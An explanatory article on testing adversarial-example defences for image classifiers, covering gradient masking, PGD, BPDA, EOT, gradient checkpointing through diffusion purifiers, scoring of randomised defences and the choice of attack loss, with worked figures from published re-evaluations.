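# Adaptive attacks on defended classifiers: checking for gradient masking with PGD step counts and attack convergence

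## What robust accuracy measures and what gradient masking does to it

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label, and researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Researchers have published many papers on defences since the early 2010s. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that appeared to concern defences. They report that most defences take one of three approaches: training the classifier on adversarial examples, adding a second model that rejects suspicious inputs, or "purifying" the input to remove the attacker's changes before classification.

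To test a defence, an evaluator changes each test image within an agreed limit to try to make the classifier mislabel it. The classifier's robust accuracy under that attack is the share of images it still labels correctly. This share depends on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the classifier, and evaluators have repeatedly concluded that a defence was strong when the attack was weak.

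### The classifier and the attacker

A neural-network classifier turns an input $x$ into one score per class, called a logit, and its answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The loss $L(x,y)$ grows as the output moves away from the correct label $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to $y$, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction and rate of change in the loss when each pixel changes slightly.

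Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, since without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The limit on changes is the perturbation budget, ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel, a budget of 8 lets the attacker move every pixel independently by up to 8 brightness levels. Changes within a small budget are assumed to leave the true class the same, so the classifier's answer should not change either. Carlini and his co-authors concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model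 that fails under this narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

The defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that comes from cryptography. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence. The defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that restricting an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations is meaningless, because a defence that only makes attacks slower does not make the classifier more robust.

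The attacker must also stay within the threat model. An adversarial example that needs a change of 12 does not refute a claim of robustness at a budget of 8.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general update, which for the ℓ∞ norm becomes

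$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $B$ is the set of images within the budget of the original. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then clips any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

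With a budget of 8, a pixel of value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can range from 92 to 108. PGD usually begins at a random point in the allowed region. If it instead starts from the unchanged image with a step of 2, and the gradient for this pixel stays positive, the first four updates give 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would give 110, but the projection returns the pixel to 108. Every later step also ends at 108 for the same reason.

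Four steps would be enough if the sign of the gradient never changed, but the gradient at one pixel depends on the values of all the others. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). As these values change together, some of the early directions turn out to be wrong. If the gradient for the pixel at 108 turns negative, the next step takes it back to 106. A longer run gives the attack time to make such corrections.

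### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity that an evaluator would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no permitted change produces a wrong label:

$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x)\big].$$

An attack $A$ tries only some of the permitted changes and hands back one image, $A(x)$. What the evaluator measures is

$$R_A = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(A(x)) = y\big].$$

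Because $A(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$, every input that counts towards $R$ also counts towards $R_A$. So $R \le R_A$ for any attack, even a badly configured one.

Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and that an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Its robust accuracy under this attack is 50%. Anyone can verify the 400 failures by checking that each changed image is within the perturbation limit and that the classifier mislabels it. For the remaining 500, the evaluator knows only that this attack, with this loss, step size and number of steps, found nothing. A better attack might succeed on some or all of them, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Athalye et al. describe the same asymmetry: an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

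Exhaustive search could settle the question in principle, but there are far too many images to check. With a budget of 8, each whole-number pixel value can take 17 values, unless it is near the ends of the scale. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which gives about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robustness for particular inputs. But in 2019, when they wrote, such proofs mostly worked for networks designed to be proved robust, and the best unproven defences appeared far more robust than anything a proof could certify.

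When two evaluations test the same model under the same threat model, the lower robust accuracy is the better estimate, provided that the adversarial examples behind it are valid. If two different defences score 60% and 50% under the same attack, the first is not necessarily more robust, since the attack may have missed more of the adversarial examples that exist for it.

### Gradient masking

An upper bound can be loose for simple reasons, such as a bug or too few steps. Gradient masking is harder to fix because adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients do not lead the attack to them.

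A defence might round every pixel down to a multiple of 8 before passing the image to the classifier. Every value from 96 to 103 then becomes 96, so a small change to the pixel of value 100 has no effect on the output. The gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and PGD leaves the pixel at 100 at every step. An attacker could still change what the classifier receives from 96 to 104 by setting the pixel to 104, well inside the budget, or to 88 by setting it to 95. The adversarial examples still exist, but an evaluator who runs plain PGD will report a robust accuracy close to the accuracy on unchanged images, and adding steps will never correct it.

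The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The paper showed that an attacker can get around such a defence by training a substitute model to imitate the target, computing adversarial examples on the substitute and using them against the target. One test used a perturbation budget of 0.3 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) to attack a model trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15. Examples computed on the model itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, and examples computed on the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Both attacks almost always failed when the model was trained with the full budget of 0.3, so the gap does not appear in every adversarially trained model.

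Later usage is broader. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts any gradient that is too small, too noisy or wrongly directed to be useful in an attack, whether or not the defender intended it. Under this definition, masking is a property of the model and is not evidence about the defender's honesty. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guidance that masking can make gradient attacks fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations at all.

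Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it unavoidable, and they found three forms of it.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. The rounding defence above is an example: a non-differentiable operation sits between the input and the loss. Numerical instability can have the same effect in a network that is differentiable on paper.
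- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or the input each time they run. An attack that computes its gradient from one random draw gets a direction suited to that draw, and the classifier will use another.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run many rounds of computation, feeding each output into the next. The gradient through such a chain is a product of many factors. Two hundred factors of one half multiply to about $10^{-60}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. (The sign step in PGD tolerates a merely small gradient, but it cannot recover a direction from zero.)

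An attacker can get around shattered gradients by using a differentiable approximation on the backward pass (BPDA), stochastic gradients by averaging over the randomness (EOT), and vanishing or exploding gradients by rewriting the problem in different variables.

Masking can also arise with no such component in the network, because the model learns it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced how this happens when developers train a classifier on the output of a single-step attack such as FGSM. Training rewards a low loss on the images that the attack produces. A model can reach that low loss by resisting every change within the budget, which is what the developers want. It can also reach it by bending the loss surface close to each training image, so that a single gradient step lands somewhere harmless:

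$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(x', y).$$

The attack's loss is then far below the worst loss available within the budget, and the training procedure cannot tell the two outcomes apart.

They checked for this in a version of Inception v3, a standard image network, that other researchers had trained against a single-step attack. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained model's gradients had a larger average norm than the ordinary model's (0.17 against 0.10), so the attack was weaker because the gradients pointed in the wrong direction, not because the loss surface had gone flat. On 10,000 test images, single-step examples computed from the trained model's own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on Inception v4, an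 undefended network, caused 36.3%. An evaluator who ran the single-step attack with full access to the model would have reported a robust accuracy of 73.4%, but an attacker who never used its gradients could reduce that to 63.7%.

Ordinary training without a defence can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on voting papers, found zero gradients in several normally trained networks and traced them to floating-point arithmetic. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so when such a prediction is correct, this gradient is zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Changing the loss function made the attack work again.

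### Adaptive attacks and the record of re-evaluation

Defences mask gradients in different ways, so an attack that worked on one defence may fail on another for reasons unrelated to robustness. The standard answer is the adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one that an evaluator builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders change the defence in response to the attack, the new defence needs a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final run on held-out test data, which loses its value once developers start tuning against it.

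"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9% when tested without added adversarial training, and partly broke the seventh. The two defences that held up to their stated claims both used forms of adversarial training.

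According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no researchers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all published with an adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. For most, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model without the defence. This is good evidence that the published evaluations overstated robustness, because twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. It does not show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

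The 2020 attacks needed no new techniques. Many researchers had tested their defences by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out what the new defence required. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed the adversarial examples. Masking is therefore one of several explanations for an inflated figure, and an evaluator who has ruled it out still needs to check the loss function. Tramèr and his co-authors added an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

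Such failures have continued. In *Position* (2025; conference version 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues judge that robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved and that many defence evaluations still lack rigour. They consider defences for language models even harder to evaluate, because neither the attacker's goal nor the set of permitted inputs is clearly defined. One example of a failed evaluation involves purification with diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one such defence on CIFAR-10, whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. A later evaluation that computed the full gradient and averaged over the randomness put it at about 46.84%. Another group, which controlled the randomness, measured 16.8% for diffusion models. The drop to 46.84% came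 from correcting the attack, but the 16.8% result also reflects different test conditions, so it is not a third measurement of the same quantity.

The problem also occurs outside adversarial examples. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concerns defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers in that field had developed defences that alter the gradients the attacks depend on, but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

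A defence suspected of gradient masking sometimes withstands adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against attacks that used a stand-in gradient. Another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, kept most of its accuracy under every adaptive attack the researchers tried, and its true gradients gave the strongest attack or came close to it. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, however, a stand-in gradient sometimes gave a stronger attack on this second defence than the true gradient did.

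## Getting a usable gradient through the whole defence

An evaluator begins by reading the defence's code and listing every operation between the input image and the final label. Papers tend to leave out smaller operations, such as resizing or rounding to whole pixel values, any of which can block a gradient. The list should include operations after the network's logits, because some defences distort the scores, vote over several runs or reject the input. For each operation, the evaluator notes whether it lacks a derivative, draws random numbers or repeats many times, since each of these problems has its own remedy.

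The attack has to pass through everything on the list. If a preprocessor $g$ cleans the image before a classifier $f$ labels it, the model under test is $f(g(x))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient as

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Here the Jacobian $J_g(x)$ contains the derivative of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. The classifier's own gradient, on the right, is usually easy to compute. Most problems come from $J_g$, which can be missing, zero, different on every run or impractical to compute.

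### Checking that the gradient exists and is correct

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, designed six automatic tests for debugging attacks. Their test for unavailable gradients fires on an image if computing the gradient returns an error or if every entry of the gradient is zero. They ran it on ten images per model before starting the attack, and counted one positive among the ten as a fault to repair. (An exact zero can also come from a saturated softmax at the output, which calls for a different loss.)

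A gradient can exist, be nonzero and still be wrong. The evaluator can find out by comparing it with finite differences, which estimate the slope of the loss from forward passes alone. For a direction $v$ of length one and a small distance $h$,

$$\frac{L(x+hv,\,y)-L(x-hv,\,y)}{2h}\approx v\cdot\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.01 and the loss is 2.314 at $x + hv$ and 2.306 at $x - hv$, where $x$ is the image. The slope along $v$ is then 0.008 divided by 0.02, or 0.4, and the dot product of the backpropagated gradient with $v$ should be nearly the same. If it is 0.05 or −0.3, the code has a fault. Checking all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image this way would take 6,144 forward passes, so testing a handful of random directions and the direction of the gradient itself is more practical. A randomised defence must use the same random numbers in both passes, or the difference in loss will mostly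 be noise.

If $h$ is too small, 32-bit rounding errors swamp the difference, and if it is too large, the curvature of the loss distorts it. Trying several values can also reveal a gradient that is correct for tiny changes but useless at the scale of the perturbation budget. In the rounding defence described earlier, a small $h$ gives a slope of zero, in agreement with backpropagation, but an $h$ of 8 brightness levels changes what the classifier receives. The attack then needs a substitute for the true derivative.

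### Replacing a component that has no useful derivative

Athalye and colleagues devised the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this purpose. The evaluator chooses a differentiable function $s$ such that $s(x)\approx g(x)$, where $g$ is the blocked component. The attack runs $g$ on the forward pass and uses the derivative of $s$ on the backward pass.

Many preprocessors, denoisers among them, return an image close to the one they were given. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, $s(x)=x$, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix. The gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ becomes

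$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In code, the attack cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies the step to the uncleaned one. In the rounding example, the pixel of value 100 reaches the classifier as 96. If the classifier's gradient there is positive and the step size is 2, the first step moves the pixel to 102, which still rounds to 96. The second step moves it to 104, which reaches the classifier unchanged.

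The stand-in replaces the defence only on the backward pass because the forward pass has to run the real defence. With the identity on both passes, the attack would optimise against the bare classifier. It might stop with the pixel at 102 because that fools the bare classifier, even though the real defence still turns 102 into 96. Athalye and colleagues tried the substitution on both passes and found it completely ineffective against one of the 2018 defences and many times less effective than BPDA against another.

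BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Each step follows a direction that is only roughly right, and the attack progresses because the errors partly cancel over many steps. Some steps also have no immediate effect, like the first one in the rounding example. A step count ample for an undefended network may therefore be too low when the attack uses a stand-in.

A missing gradient can make a defence look much more robust than it is, as with a JPEG defence that Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated. Das and colleagues had proposed compressing every image before classification, but JPEG compression involves rounding, which blocks the gradient. Pintor and colleagues tested this defence on 100 images, using a network with an extra layer that distorts the output scores. The evaluation as originally set up triggered the test for unavailable gradients and gave a robust accuracy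 of 0.85.

To try to get round the problem, the original developers had then run DeepFool, an attack that searches for a nearby point where the label changes, against the network without compression and fed the resulting images to the full defence. This transfer attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.74. Another of the six tests, which needs no numerical threshold, detects the weakness in this attack. It fires when an example fools the surrogate model used to build the example but not the real target, and it fired here.

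For the repair, Pintor and colleagues used BPDA for both the compression and the output layer. They also replaced DeepFool with PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and so produces examples that are harder to undo. Robust accuracy fell to 0.01, or one image in 100. (Their text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

BPDA accounts for only part of the fall from 0.74, because the attack changed at the same time. A stronger transfer attack, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had already reached 0.51 without any gradient through the compression. The fall from 0.51 to 0.01 is a fairer, though still rough, measure of what the evaluators gained by attacking the real defence.

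### Averaging over randomness

When a defence crops, resizes or adds noise at random, expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks its average output. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x f(t_n(x)).$$

At every step, EOT draws $N$ transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages the results. It combines easily with BPDA when a component is both random and non-differentiable.

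Pintor and colleagues also have a test that shows when averaging is necessary. It draws $s$ images at random from a small ball around the original and measures how much the loss varies among them:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\,1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the original image and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th neighbour. They used 100 neighbours within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, and the test fires if $V(x)$ is at least 10%. An image with a loss of 2.0 whose neighbours differ from it by 0.3 on average has a $V$ of 15%, which is far too much variation for such a tiny change. The test can also fire on a deterministic network with a jagged loss surface, such as k-Winners-Take-All, where the remedy is to average gradients over small random changes to the input.

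The test fired on all ten images tried with Guo and colleagues' defence, which applies random geometric transformations. The original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 0.32, and two automated versions of PGD without EOT reduced it to 0.12. Adding EOT, using more steps and correcting which image the attack returned reduced it to zero.

Before adding EOT, it helps to run PGD with the defence's randomness fixed, by drawing one set of random numbers and reusing it on every run. If PGD still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, and averaging more samples will not help. If PGD succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness and see how many EOT samples the attack needs. Success with fixed randomness is not a result to report, because a real attacker would not know which numbers the defence will draw.

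The noise in an EOT gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, $N$, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured this noise for a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model. For each value of $N$, they computed the gradient 20 times on the same CIFAR-10 image and measured the spread of the results. The spread fell steeply until $N$ was about 64 and then levelled off. They recommend 10 samples as a practical default and at least 64 where accuracy matters. Most earlier evaluations of such defences used 10 to 20.

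Those numbers come from one image and one defence, so an evaluator should repeat the measurement on the defence being tested. This takes little compute compared with the attack, which runs the defence forwards and backwards 2,000 times per image if it uses 100 steps and 20 samples per step.

### Differentiating through long loops

Some defences clean an image with an optimisation loop, for instance by searching for the closest image that a generative model can produce. The gradient through such a loop can vanish or explode, which Athalye and colleagues avoid by reparameterisation. They write the image as $x=h(z)$, choosing a differentiable function $h$ such that

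$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

Since $h$ only produces images that the loop leaves unchanged, $f(g(h(z)))$ equals $f(h(z))$, and the attack can compute the gradient without differentiating through the loop. In the example, $h$ would be the generative model, and the attack would search over its input $z$. The resulting image must stay within the perturbation budget of the original and fool the classifier after passing through the real loop, which may not reproduce $h(z)$ exactly.

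A diffusion purifier has no obvious function of this kind. It first mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. It then removes the noise by running a large network repeatedly, typically 100 times on CIFAR-10. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate values of every run in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking just five denoising steps of a 2 GB model takes up to 25 GB.

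Gradient checkpointing removes most of this cost. The forward pass stores only the image after each step, along with the noise. The backward pass starts from the last step, recomputes one step at a time from its stored image, and applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient, provided that each recomputed step is identical to the original. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compared it with ordinary backpropagation on another iterative purifier. Checkpointing doubled the running time but kept memory use constant, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

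### Faulty gradients in diffusion purification

DiffPure is the diffusion defence with the published robust accuracy of 70.64%. Its developers estimated its gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Later that year, *DiffAttack* attributed the failure of standard attacks on such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness, and added loss terms to compensate.

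Kassis and colleagues found a more mundane cause when they inspected the code of earlier evaluations that used checkpointing. They report faults in every implementation. In one, the forward pass and the checkpointing code stored the time variable in different number formats. The rounding differences were tiny at each step but accumulated, so the backward pass recomputed slightly different steps from those the forward pass had taken. On a CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual setting, the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient.

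Another fault affected guided purifiers such as GDMP, which compare the image with the original input throughout denoising to preserve its content. The input therefore affects the result both as the starting point and through every comparison, but earlier code computed the gradient only through the starting point. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which software libraries omit by default. For GDMP, the resulting error was many times larger than the correct gradient.

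The third problem was in the code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, which ran the forward pass in short steps but then computed derivatives for longer steps at the images stored from the short ones. Taking fewer, longer steps is a legitimate approximation, called the surrogate process, if the attack uses them for both the forward and backward passes. Because the code mixed the two step sizes, its derivatives were incorrect for both processes.

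All of these gradients existed and were nonzero, so the test for unavailable gradients would have passed them. Kassis and colleagues check their own code by confirming that every recomputed image exactly matches the stored one. Du and colleagues compare checkpointed gradients with ordinary backpropagation where memory allows, and find that they agree to within about one part in a million. Kassis and colleagues' image check would catch the faulty time variable and the mixed step lengths, but not a missing guidance path, because the images match whether or not the gradient follows that path. Comparing the gradient with finite differences on the complete defence would catch all three errors.

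The gradient's effect is clearest when the scoring stays the same. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with several methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and scored the final images by averaging the classifier's output over 50 new purifications.

| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA | 93.72% | 86.08% |
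| DiffAttack | 93.33% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate process | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| Full gradient | 93.33% | 41.76% |

The adjoint result comes from a smaller sample than the others, and the surrogate process starts from a lower accuracy. Neither difference is large enough to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

BPDA does badly here even though a purified image looks much like the original. The condition $g(x)\approx x$ concerns only the function's values, and two functions with similar values can have very different slopes. A purifier is a neural network with its own weaknesses, and Kassis and colleagues argue that exact gradients work by making the purifier produce an image that the classifier mislabels. An attack that treats the purifier as the identity cannot exploit these weaknesses.

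An exact gradient is not always enough either. Du and colleagues also studied a defence that purifies images by descending an energy function $U$, a network's score for how unnatural an image looks. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient of $U$, so the Jacobian of a step is

$$I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ sets the step length. The published network used leaky ReLU activations, which make $U$ piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, the Jacobian reduces to $I$, and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA with the identity. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth activations, on which BPDA left a robust accuracy of 49.80% and the full gradient left 6.08%. They measured 53.5% for the original network. The 6.08% is a strong reason to doubt the original defence, but it is a measurement of a different network.

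Evaluations published in 2026 obtain gradients in different ways. *AMRM-Pure* used full gradients, and *NADD* used them where possible and the surrogate process elsewhere. *TARO* used a one-step approximation, while *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* used BPDA with EOT because backpropagating through the purifier was too computationally demanding. Such approximations can leave a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. An evaluator without enough compute to use full gradients on the whole test set can still use them on a few dozen images and compare the full-gradient and approximate attacks on those images.

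### Scoring a randomised defence

A randomised defence sometimes mislabels an unattacked image by chance. *Keep It Real* reports such errors from a diffusion purifier on images that the classifier otherwise labelled correctly. An attack that checks the label after every step and stops at the first mistake counts these errors as successes. If a purifier causes a mistake on 2% of draws, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 independent checks is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

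To avoid counting lucky draws, the evaluator saves the final image for each input and scores it on random numbers that the attack never used. Du and colleagues did this with DiffAttack. DiffPure's published robust accuracy under that attack was 46.88%, but they measured 61.57% with 50 fresh purifications per image. They used different images from the original evaluation, so the change in scoring may not explain the entire difference.

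Scoring on several draws also makes the result more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.36 percentage points with one purification per image and 1.67 points with 50. The extra draws take little compute because they need no gradients. For the energy-based defence, scoring the saved images took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

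The evaluator must also decide what counts as a failure, which depends on how people will use the defence. Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of mislabelling each purified copy of an adversarial image. A system that classifies one purified copy fails 10% of the time. If an attacker can submit the same image to this system ten times and needs only one success, the chance of failure rises to $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If the system instead purifies ten copies of the same image and takes a majority vote, the chance that more than half the labels are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

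Kassis and colleagues used their corrected gradients with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, to repeat earlier evaluations under several such rules. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | What counts as a failure | Earlier gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | An error on one purification of the final image | 62.11% | 48.05% |
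| DiffPure | An error on any of 20 purifications of the final image | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| DiffPure | An error on any of 10 purifications at any step | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | An error on any of 20 purifications of the final image | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| GDMP | An error on any of 10 purifications at any step | 31.05% | 7.03% |

The earlier figures come from other papers, which used different test images and sometimes a different attack, so the differences do not measure the effect of the gradient repair alone. But they go in the same direction in every row, and most are too large for the choice of images to explain.

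The lowest figures need more caution. Under the any-step rule, an attack of 100 steps gets up to 1,000 draws per input and stops at the first error, which brings back the problem of lucky draws. Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images with a single purification per image, which gave 89.06%. That accuracy would be lower if one error in many draws counted as a failure there too, so the fall from 89.06% to 17.19% overstates the effect of the attack. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule and the same number of draws to both sets of images.

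Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% with 10 purified copies and 47.72% with 128, close to the 41.76% that Du and colleagues obtained by averaging over 50. On this evidence, a DiffPure system that combines many copies has a robust accuracy of at most 40% to 48% at this budget, well below the published 70.64%. MimicDiffusion, a later defence that uses the input only as guidance, fell further, from a published 92.67% to 25.78% under majority voting, once the attack included the guidance gradients.

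Kassis and colleagues also report accuracies between 0% and about 3% under majority voting, using an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to the image. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so its results use a different threat model and do not lower the accuracy estimates for a budget of 8/255.

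## Choosing the loss function for the attack

Once the gradient is correct, the evaluator must choose what the attack maximises. The goal is a wrong label, but a label either changes or stays the same, so it has no useful gradient. Attacks instead maximise a loss that stands in for misclassification. This loss should be easy to optimise, so that its gradient leads PGD to higher values from most starting points. It should also be consistent, so that a higher loss means a more successful attack. Checking the gradient won't reveal an inconsistent loss, because PGD can maximise it and still return images that the classifier labels correctly.

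### Consistency

Let $z_i$ be the logit for class $i$ and $p_i$ its softmax probability. The cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The main alternative is the logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for attacks in 2017:

$$M(x,y)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

The margin is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that if the permitted region contains an adversarial example, the highest margin in that region is positive. A perfect optimiser maximising the margin would therefore always find an adversarial example if one existed.

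When there are more than two classes, a correctly classified image can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. Suppose a ten-class network gives one image a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and about 0.067 for each of the other nine. The network classifies this image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. A second image gets 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a single wrong one, so it is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 0.80. Given these two images, a perfect optimiser would return the first. Misclassification is certain only once the loss passes 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), because the correct class then has a probability below a tenth and some other class must have a higher one. Tramèr and colleagues still treat cross-entropy as the usual starting point for an attack.

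They found a worse inconsistency in the evaluation of a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training. This defence has one detector per class, and each detector gives the image a score $h_i(x)$. In one version, the label is the class with the highest score, and the system rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x').$$

This loss ignores the score of the correct class. Suppose the attack can reach two images. On the first, the detector for the correct class gives 9 and the highest-scoring wrong detector gives 6. On the second, they give 2 and 3. The second image fools the system, but the first has the higher loss. Removing the perturbation budget would not help, since the attack could keep raising all the scores together.

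Tramèr and colleagues replaced this loss with one that raises $h_t-\max_{i\neq t}h_i$ for a target class $t$ until $t$ is slightly ahead, then raises $h_t$ alone to get the image past the rejection threshold. They ran this attack for 100 steps with each wrong class as the target, and set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

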